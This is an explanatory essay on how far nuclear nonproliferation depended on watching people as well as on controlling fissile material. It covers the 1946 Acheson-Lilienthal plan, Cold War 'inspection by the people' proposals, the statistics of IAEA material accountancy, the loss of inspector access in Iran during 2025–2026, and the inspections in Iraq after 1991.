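# How far nuclear nonproliferation relied on watching people as well as guarding fissile material

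## What the nuclear regime controls, and what counts as watching people

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to countries and groups that do not have them. Since 1945 governments have built up treaties, inspections, trade rules and guarded stores for this purpose, which specialists together call the nonproliferation regime. Much of the regime concerns fissile material, which every nuclear bomb needs. This material is either plutonium or uranium highly enriched in uranium-235, and both are difficult to make. A common explanation of why the bomb has spread so little is therefore that governments controlled the scarce ingredient and had no need to police people.

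### Why a bomb needs fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few materials can sustain one. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, told the American government that uranium is the only natural substance that can. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large stock of uranium to start the process.

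Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb because less than 1% of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons usually use about 90%. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium, and the operator must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

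Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the material and the effort around it, while the energy itself is cheap. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first nuclear bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 prices.

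The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and calls this a significant quantity. A parcel of a few kilograms is much easier to overlook than an enrichment complex on the 1946 model, which matters a good deal once the worry shifts from governments to thieves.

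### The parts of the regime

The nuclear regime centres on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Arian Pregenzer, a nonproliferation specialist retired from the US Sandia National Laboratories, described its bargain in a 2012 article. Five states that already had the bomb (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get it. All other members promise not to acquire it and to accept IAEA inspection of their civilian nuclear material and facilities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from all members to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

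IAEA safeguards check that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. They rely mainly on material accountancy, in which inspectors audit a ledger of measured quantities much as a bank audits cash. Seals and cameras back up the accounting. Safeguards specialists call these "containment and surveillance", but "surveillance" misleads outsiders, because the cameras are there to watch material rather than people.

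Supplier controls apply to trade. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate what they would sell and to whom. The controls cover reactors, uranium and dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also serve a weapons programme. Physical protection means the guards, fences, locks and alarms around the material. Each state is responsible for its own, although the United States paid for a great deal of it in Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. National intelligence is not part of the treaty. Governments use satellites, intercepted messages and human sources (informants, defectors and recruited agents) to look for work that states have not declared to the IAEA.

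Pregenzer describes a system that grew in response to shocks. The IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of a black market run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan led to the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states practise intercepting suspicious cargo. Most of the changes, in her account, strengthened control over the supply of "nuclear material, technology and expertise". Material can be locked up and accounted for, but expertise is harder to control because much of it is in people's heads.

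"Watching people" here means any measure aimed at identified people or groups, such as vetting, informants, interviews, travel bans, prosecution or killing. It includes putting a named buyer on a blacklist and recruiting an engineer who works at a construction site. Photographing the site by satellite does not count, nor does refusing an export licence for a type of pump, which is control of goods. A camera trained on a fuel store counts as watching material, even if a technician walks through the picture.

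### The claim under test

The strongest form of the claim is that fissile material is the only bomb ingredient with no substitute, and very few bomb-makers can produce it. On this view, governments could track uranium and plutonium and leave physicists, engineers and everybody else alone, and the results proved them right. By 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons, nobody believed that any non-state group had ever possessed one, and nobody had used an atomic bomb in an attack since Nagasaki. If the claim is right, a chokepoint-only strategy (one that controls a scarce input and leaves people unmonitored) has had at least one great success.

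The counts in that paragraph come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), as does the thought experiment that gives the claim much of its appeal. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had discovered that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had reached President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt had banned nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, universities would have closed their physics departments, and the expelled students would have guessed at the reason until some of them were right. Even if the secret had held in the United States, scientists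 abroad would have discovered it themselves.

In Bostrom's hypothetical world of easily made nuclear weapons, governments would struggle to control the ingredients, because metal is everywhere, old window glass lasts for decades, and people would hide their batteries. After a few cities had been destroyed, Bostrom expects governments to punish possession harshly, including by on-the-spot execution, and to enforce the ban through paid informant networks, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the other, order collapses. He concludes that in the real world "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

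Nielsen draws much the same lesson about plutonium: nobody knows an easy way to make it, and the nonproliferation regime controls what exists. Both seem right on the main point. The world avoided the informant state in the thought experiment because fissile material is scarce.

Bostrom's thought experiment argues that if the ingredients are common, governments must watch everyone. It does not show that scarcity removes the need to watch people altogether. Scarcity may only have reduced the number of people governments had to watch, from whole populations to those who handle, make or try to buy the material. Bostrom thinks a general defence against such inventions would take worldwide real-time surveillance, but for biology he also suggests the more limited measures of background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories. Whether the nuclear regime relied on similarly limited surveillance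 depends on what governments actually did.

### The 1946 plan: own the material, so as not to police the people

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, the first American plan for controlling the bomb, had already addressed what would happen if the ingredients were common. The report, which also explained uranium to the government, was the work of five consultants whom a State Department committee under Dean Acheson had appointed that January. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three company executives.

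Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron". But it required uranium, and rich uranium deposits occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the problem. This is the original form of the chokepoint idea, though the consultants did not think the chokepoint would prevent misuse on its own.

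The popular scheme at the time was to outlaw the bomb, let each country run its own mines and reactors, and send inspectors to check. The board began with this scheme and rejected it unanimously. Peaceful and military work share many steps, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owners of a legal activity meant to do with it. He would need to know as much about the plant as the people running it. Good scientists would not want a job that consisted largely of auditing strangers and looking for bad faith. Rivalry between nations would also give every government a motive to cheat, if only from fear that the others were cheating.

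In 1946 the board, a well-informed group that included Oppenheimer, believed that inspecting nationally owned plants would mean watching the members of a profession. According to an estimate in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, guarding against diversion at a single diffusion plant, one kind of enrichment factory, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check "individuals personally" as well as accounts and instruments, and to question people regardless of rank. It would be especially important to keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably students lived and worked. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

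Their alternative was international ownership. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants everywhere, leaving safer work to nations and private researchers. This would remove the rivalry and make violations easier to identify. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever he says the uranium is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes such a mine as a "red light" because nobody has to wait for proof of misuse. Inspectors would have to question people and follow their careers to establish purpose, but they can leave most people alone if they need only establish that a mine exists. Ownership was partly a way to avoid policing scientists. Barnard and colleagues warned that attempts to suppress inquiry had historically ended in "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars".

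Inspection remained a vital part of the plan. They conceded that a government might conceal even a vast effort, and they pointed out that the great size of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was "not a law of nature".

The United States took a version of this idea to the United Nations later in 1946 as the Baruch Plan, which failed because governments would not give up their mines and reactors. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis on how the control systems came about, finds that states in later negotiations also saw the merit of strong controls but set them aside to protect their sovereignty. Euratom, the European atomic community of 1957, came closest to the original idea, since it formally owned its members' special fissile material, though France insisted on keeping its freedom to develop weapons. The IAEA got less authority, but its founding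 statute gives inspectors access to places, data and persons, so the right to approach people existed on paper from the beginning.

The regime that emerged leaves plants in national hands and sends inspectors to check them, which is much closer to what the board rejected than to what it proposed. If it worked anyway, there are at least three possible reasons, and only the first favours the claim. The board may have overrated the need to watch people. Somebody other than the inspectors may have done the watching. Or most states may never have wanted the bomb badly enough to cheat. On this last point, Pregenzer notes that many believe American-style security guarantees, under which an ally promises protection, prevented proliferation in Europe and Asia.

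### "Inspection by the people"

A decade later, some advocates of disarmament revived the argument from the opposite side. They decided that inspecting objects would always leave gaps, and that people were the remedy.

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited a study of how to verify a ban on producing major weapons, especially long-range missiles. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) listed serious gaps in verification. Aircraft could not spot well-hidden missiles that were ready to fire, rocket fuels and guidance parts came in too many varieties to police, and materials accounting could not establish how many weapons a country had already made. But any large secret programme needed a workforce, and one defector could expose it. Melman estimated that building 200 to 400 missiles, enough to devastate a large country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years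 of labour.

He therefore proposed "inspection by the people". The treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectors would get radio and television time to explain what to look for, and would keep mailing themselves test letters to find out whether the government was tampering with the mail. Informants would receive protection and, if necessary, help leaving the country.

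Lewis Bohn arrived at a similar idea independently. He wanted each government to make it a crime to hide knowledge of a violation from the international agency, and he favoured rewards. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper from the American research institute RAND, described the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Szilard suggested giving the informant a tax-free million dollars, which the accused government would pay and the informant would return if the information proved false.

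In 1958 Melman's colleague William Evan arranged opinion polls in six countries, through Gallup and its affiliates, that asked people whether they would report someone in their own country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. In Japan 83% said yes, in the United States 80% and in Britain 50%, with France, India and West Germany in between. Among scientists and engineers 84% said yes, against 69% of the public, according to the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) in *Societal Verification*. These figures are weak evidence that people would have reported their own government, which was the case that mattered, because respondents may not have understood "someone" to include it, as the lawyer Barry Portnoy (1971) pointed out in *Arms Control Procedure*. Nobody polled the Soviet Union, and Melman doubted that the method would help much there.

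Portnoy had other objections. A hostile government could stop an informant from collecting his reward or leaving the country. Citizens caught between a treaty and their own rulers would probably do nothing. False reports, honest or planted, might overwhelm the inspectors or set off repeated crises. He still thought the method worth trying as a supplement. His example was the number of warheads on a missile, which no satellite photograph could show but the people who fitted them would know.

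Governments did not take up the idea of turning whole populations into an inspection force. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to it, and Khrushchev said he would sign at any time. Portnoy reports that by 1971 politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for years. Bansak (2012), in a short history for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, connects the idea's decline with the worsening Cold War and with reconnaissance satellites, which gave verification a new focus. Rotblat tried to revive it after the Soviet collapse, in a form closer to what the 1946 board had found so obnoxious. Scientists would keep a register of their colleagues and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought they could do this "without appearing to spy", though he admitted the stigma was one of the hardest problems.

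The failure of these proposals partly supports the claim, since the regime achieved whatever success it had without a public duty to inform. But the proposals lapsed because political conditions were unfavorable and a better camera became available, and nobody had shown that controlling material was enough. Espionage also continued. When Portnoy discusses how a government might check a citizen's report, he assumes that it already has satellites and spies.

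### Four questions, and two kinds of adversary

"Did the regime watch people?" is too blunt a question, since the answer is plainly yes if one background check counts. Ten cases, from the IAEA's ledger to current proposals for controlling AI hardware, allow a finer answer if each faces the same four questions:

1. Who was watched: a few named individuals, the staff of a plant, a profession, or the public?
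2. What triggered it: a job application, an anomaly in the accounts, a suspicious order, a tip?
3. Who did the watching: an employer, an international inspector, a customs office, the police, a foreign intelligence service?
4. What followed for the person: an interview, a lost job, a travel ban, prison, death?

Under Melman's scheme, almost anyone in industry could have been reported by a workmate to an international inspectorate, and could then have faced trial outside the national courts. Routine vetting at a weapons plant covers far fewer people, all of whom have applied for the job, and the usual penalty is losing it. Both count as watching people, but they differ too much for a single verdict on them to be useful.

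The answers may also depend on whom the regime is trying to stop. A state that wants a bomb can build its own plants, hire thousands of people and make it treason to talk about them. Its difficulty is producing the material undetected, and safeguards, export controls and foreign intelligence all make that harder. Thieves and terrorists can't realistically build an enrichment plant, so they need a few kilograms that somebody else has made. The obstacle for them is physical protection, which includes the honesty of insiders. In nuclear security, an insider is a person with authorised access who could steal, sabotage or leak. Vetting insiders may prevent a theft, but it doesn't stop a government that has ordered its own staff to build a bomb.

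Melman's hope that one defector would be enough to expose a violation also depended on a workforce of thousands. Portnoy noticed that this hope weakens as the group shrinks. A small cabal of scientists and politicians might assemble three or four warheads in breach of a total ban, with hardly anyone in a position to report it. For the same reason, an inspectorate that waits for letters from the public might never hear of a gang of thieves.

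By Bostrom's count, nine states and no non-state groups have nuclear weapons. That is roughly what one would expect if the main barrier is producing the fissile material, which states can do and non-state groups cannot. The count doesn't show how much of the non-state groups' failure is due to the material being scarce and physically secured, and how much to vetting the people with access to it.

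## IAEA material accountancy

The IAEA's accounting system comes closer than any other part of the nonproliferation regime to controlling material without watching people, so the chokepoint claim is most likely to hold here.

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA that follow a standard text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) quotes the text's objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". The drafters also hoped that the risk of early detection would deter governments from trying.

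### How the accounts work

Before any material arrives, the operator sends the IAEA a description of the plant through its government, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The IAEA and the government then divide the site into material balance areas, which are zones whose boundaries let the operator measure all the material that goes in or out. A small research reactor may be a single area. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, usually has separate areas for the arriving fuel, the chemical process and the finished product. The IAEA and the government also agree on key measurement points, where the operator can weigh, sample or count the material.

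Counting nuclear material is easy at a reactor, because fuel comes in assemblies with serial numbers. It is much harder at bulk-handling plants, where the material is a powder, liquid or gas and every figure in the accounts is an estimate with some error. Most of the argument about accountancy concerns these plants.

The plant operator keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments, and losses to waste and radioactive decay. The national authority sends the IAEA reports based on this ledger. Usually once a year, the operator stops work to clean out the equipment and measure all the material on site, a process called the physical inventory. Inspectors check the inventory by comparing the plant's records with the government's reports. They also pick items at random, weigh them, take radiation readings, and send small samples to the IAEA's own laboratory. An operator who wanted to cheat would therefore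 have to falsify the material as well as the records.

The inventory closes the balance for the period:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of material a plant should have minus the amount it measures in an inventory. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If it measures only 590 kg, the MUF is 10 kg, which is more than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. MUF is negative when the plant measures more than it should have.

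Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit. After measuring a container, they can close it with a seal that shows any tampering and point a camera at the store. As long as the seal is intact and the camera footage has no gaps, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge and can keep using the earlier measurement. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure again.

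The IAEA defines "significant" and "timely" numerically. The time target depends on how much work the material would still need before it could go into a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detecting its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
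| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed values of this kind in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The IAEA accepted them as such and has never made them requirements. It may also allow itself more time to detect a diversion in a state that applies the Additional Protocol, if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear work.

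Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the one-month detection target was badly chosen. The IAEA estimated that a state that had prepared everything else could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so the warning might come too late. A month is also too short for diplomacy to stop a determined government. He added that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the targets implied.

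### Why a large plant can mislay a bomb's worth

At a plant of that size, the 10 kg in the example above is almost no evidence that anyone took plutonium. If the measurements of 8,000 kg of plutonium a year have an uncertainty of 1%, one standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

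The inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. If they accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. That makes 3.29 in all, or about 3.3:

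3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

On the same assumptions, someone who removed 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this criticism in 1990. His result for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan was 246 kg, slightly less than in the example because it implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. The physicist Edwin Lyman returned to the criticism fifteen years later in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Lyman (2005) explains that the IAEA had long known it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at such a plant, so it had used a relaxed goal based on what the instruments of the day could find. It dropped that goal from its criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that it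 also hid an embarrassing weakness.

Better instruments reduce the smallest detectable loss only in proportion to the measurement error. Halving the error to 0.5% halves that loss to about 132 kg. Reducing it to 8 kg by measurement alone would require an error of about 0.03%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but in real plants many are not. At a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. PNC, the operator, could measure the stuck powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that a bomb's worth was missing. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a pressure group in Washington, made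 the discrepancy public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, PNC announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the arriving fuel should have contained. A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal cladding of the fuel. Lyman wondered how anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

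Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium at Tokai, and the innocent explanations are probably right. But the accounts took years to support them, while the IAEA aimed to detect any diversion within one month. This criticism applies to few places, since Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons to have built reprocessing on a commercial scale. Accountancy is much more convincing at reactors, where inspectors count whole fuel assemblies.

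### Seals, cameras and faster accounts

Defenders of safeguards reply that a thief or a cheating government must move the plutonium out as well as hide the loss in the measurement error, and that the IAEA can watch the routes. Safeguards on a finished-product store with few doors, under seal and camera, do not depend on the 264 kg calculation. Inspectors have used the same approach where measurement works badly. Some of the scrap at Tokai was so impure that instruments could measure its plutonium only to within 10 to 50%. In 2000 the IAEA reported that it was using containment and surveillance for the receipt and storage of fuel scrap at one Japanese facility.

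Cameras and seals are less useful inside the chemical process. A picture of a pipe doesn't show how much plutonium is flowing through it, and inspectors can't put a seal on a moving liquid.

Since 1995 inspectors at enrichment plants have also wiped surfaces near the machines and analysed the dust, because an operator who makes HEU can hardly avoid releasing a few particles. Miller, quoted by Cochran, thought this had dramatically improved the chance of catching secret HEU production at a declared plant. The dust can show that someone has made HEU, but not how much.

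For the reprocessing plants, the main proposal was near-real-time accounting, in which the operator uses process instruments to estimate the balance every few days or weeks without emptying the plant. Monthly balances in the 8,000 kg plant would each cover about 667 kg, so a 1% error would be under 7 kg and the detectable loss about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. This would make a sudden loss much easier to detect. A slow loss remains much harder to detect because a badly calibrated tank gives the same error every month, and those errors add up over the year.

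An accident tested the idea at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In 2001 officials of its operator, BNFL, and of Euratom, which inspects civilian plants in Europe, told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" there. In May 2005 the public learned that a pipe feeding one of the plant's accounting tanks had leaked for eight months before the staff noticed. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped inside the plant, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. In its review of the accident, BNFL said the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything like real time.

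Lyman called the 2001 claim a bluff, but he gave the accountants some credit because the safeguards department noticed the anomaly in March 2005, before any safety instrument alerted the staff. One British plant does not prove that faster accounting cannot work, but it does show that the reply to Miller depends on how well the staff run the system and whether someone looks at the figures, and the scarcity of plutonium does not guarantee either.

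### What the inspectors do not ask about people

The objective in INFCIRC/153 concerns amounts of material and the time it takes to notice their loss, not who took missing plutonium. Because the objective includes the words "for purposes unknown", inspectors don't have to prove what the material was for either. The state is answerable for the material, and if its explanation doesn't satisfy the IAEA, the agency's Board of Governors can find the state in breach of its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The national police handle any search for a culprit.

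IAEA material accountancy differs greatly from the tracking of scientists that the 1946 board expected. The IAEA's statute lets inspectors approach people, but for routine inspections INFCIRC/153 limits their access to agreed points in the plant and to the records. Inspectors still talk to staff if a scale is faulty or an entry is missing. The agreement provides for individual scrutiny only of the inspectors themselves. The IAEA must give the government each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government may reject the candidate.

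Judged by the four questions, accountancy therefore involves almost no monitoring of people. It singles out no one on the staff, a discrepancy in the figures triggers it, international inspectors do the checking, and the consequences fall on a government. The claim under test is right in this respect. Governments built a worldwide system to control scarce fissile material, and that system does not include a register of physicists.

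Both critics of the method, however, looked to people to cover its gaps. Cochran wrote that a state with a working reprocessing plant could divert limited amounts of plutonium with little risk of detection by the IAEA, "absent an informer". His reasoning was the same as Miller's. Inventory differences at such plants run to between 0.5 and 1% of throughput, so the error reaches a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month at a large plant, and in about a year at a pilot plant a tenth of the size. He therefore thought that somebody who worked at the plant might expose a diversion that measurements could miss.

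The other gap is theft. Lyman pointed out that the IAEA has no formal authority over threats from groups below the level of the state, which each country must deal with through its own accounting and security. He thought stricter accounting would help against both kinds of adversary, because the records that reveal cheating by an operator also reveal theft by an employee. But they reveal it only after it has happened. Political pressure may work on a government caught diverting plutonium, but it will not work on a terrorist group that has escaped with a few kilograms. Preventing theft depends partly on controlling who enters the building, and the rules for that, which Lyman called access authorisation programmes, are outside the IAEA's remit. He considered this division increasingly artificial.

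So the absence of people from the IAEA's system is weak evidence that nobody needed to watch them. Governments kept that job for themselves.

### When the inspectors cannot get in

Even the best accounts go out of date if nobody can check the material, as happened in Iran. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. On 13 June, Israel began a bombing campaign that hit nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

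The IAEA's last useful figure for Iran's highly enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on that date, based on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and plant operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran would probably enrich it further before making a bomb.

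This uranium counts as HEU, so the one-month target applies to it. By the end of July 2025 the IAEA was already telling Iran that verification was overdue. The IAEA explains in its February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, that the longer inspectors cannot check an inventory, the greater the risk that they can give no assurance about it.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. A September 2025 agreement in Cairo set out procedures for inspections, but in November Iran declared it terminated. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%,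 but the IAEA could not tell what the vehicles or the tunnels contained. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the inspectors stopped work once more. They returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia.

In the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that it was "more than a year" since the agency lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's declared HEU, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of HEU, and it does not know the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It is therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, pointed out that this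 is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything.

The report also covers an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. As Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. (Undeclared plants are a harder problem, for which the Additional Protocol exists, and Iran stopped applying that in February 2021.)

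Iran and the IAEA disagree about who is to blame for the gap in the agency's records. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board of Governors that "this loss of continuity has a cause," meaning the American and Israeli attacks (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Grossi maintains that Iran may not suspend its obligations under any circumstances or make them conditional on an end to threats. The Board sided with him in September 2026 and referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The attacks did break the chain of records, as Najafi says, but the visits of late 2025 suggest that Iran's refusal now keeps it broken, at least at the undamaged sites.

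Some of the damage to IAEA monitoring in Iran predates the 2025 war. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and would never be able to restore it. Inspectors can weigh uranium again if Iran shows it to them, but they cannot observe centrifuge production that took place after the cameras were removed.

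To account for the uranium again, inspectors would start with a report from Iran on what it has and where, then check it by measurement. Even so, if the bombing burst or buried some of the containers, inspectors could be left with an unexplainable gap of one significant quantity, which is about 42 kg of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on site with IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, by Tabnak's account, President Trump declared the memorandum over.

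The American government has meanwhile turned to human sources. The State Department is offering up to $20 million, and possible relocation, to people with information about Iran's nuclear work. The offer resembles Szilard's proposed reward for informants. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt the IAEA's inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering" for Washington. Iran also wrote to the IAEA about the need for confidentiality, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Grossi replied on 12 November that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

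## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: undeclared work and interviews with scientists

The problem in Iraq before 1991 was different from the one in Iran, where inspectors lost track of uranium they had already measured. In Iraq, inspectors kept track of the uranium they knew about, but the government worked on a bomb in places they did not inspect.

### A weapons programme beside inspected reactors

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. France and the Soviet Union had supplied its research reactors, which used HEU fuel, and IAEA inspectors checked that the fuel was still there. They did not know that Iraqi scientists at the same centre were experimenting with ways to enrich uranium and had separated small amounts of plutonium. Iraq also had undeclared sites at Tarmiya, where it enriched uranium with electromagnets; Rashdiyah, where it developed centrifuges; and Al Atheer,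 where it worked on weaponisation, which means turning fissile material into a usable explosive device.

Uranium that Iraq never declared could not appear as material unaccounted for, because it was missing from both the ledger and the measurements. The IAEA's first safeguards system, in 1961, covered only particular reactors and supplies (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, 2020). The NPT extended safeguards to all the nuclear material in a member's peaceful programme, but inspectors still concentrated on what governments declared.

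The scarcity of fissile material delayed Iraq, as the claim under test predicts. When the American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991, none of Iraq's enrichment methods had produced uranium fit for a weapon. Its quickest source was the fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. Iraqi officials told the IAEA in 1995 that soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990 they had started a crash programme to extract the HEU from that fuel and make a bomb. They never completed it. Such a delay is most useful, however, if somebody notices what the government is doing in the meantime.

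### What exposed the programme

The Security Council made the 1991 ceasefire conditional on Iraq disclosing and giving up its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The early leads came from defectors, aerial and satellite photographs, environmental samples, and Iraqi files that inspectors seized, which named staff and suppliers. The inspectors had much wider powers than the IAEA has in an ordinary country because Iraq had just lost a war.

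Iraq controlled whom inspectors met. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, IAEA veterans of Iraq recall that until August 1995 they dealt mostly with briefed spokesmen who did not really understand the centrifuge work. Some of the world's best centrifuge experts puzzled over an Iraqi design for two years before Iraq produced the man who could explain it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. The veteran who told this story thought that four years of work on the centrifuge programme could have taken four months if inspectors had met the right people from the start.

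Inspectors also used interviews to correct the written record. Staff had written reports claiming good progress, and only later admitted how badly some of the work had gone. The inspectors did not believe that two teams whose work overlapped had never cooperated, until they put both teams at one table and saw that they clearly hated each other.

The turning point came on 8 August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, he had been responsible for developing and making Iraq's banned weapons. On 20 August, Iraqi officials diverted Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, on his way to Baghdad airport and took him to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. The farm held documents, computer disks and videos, which The Independent reported were surprisingly clean for items kept on a chicken farm. Iraq handed over hundreds of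 thousands of pages on its secret nuclear work, according to the United Nations (1995).

Ekeus first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, two days after the visit to the farm. The defection had already revealed a great deal by then, because the government had released the documents without waiting to learn what Kamel would say. It presumably feared what he would disclose and wanted to blame him for hiding the documents.

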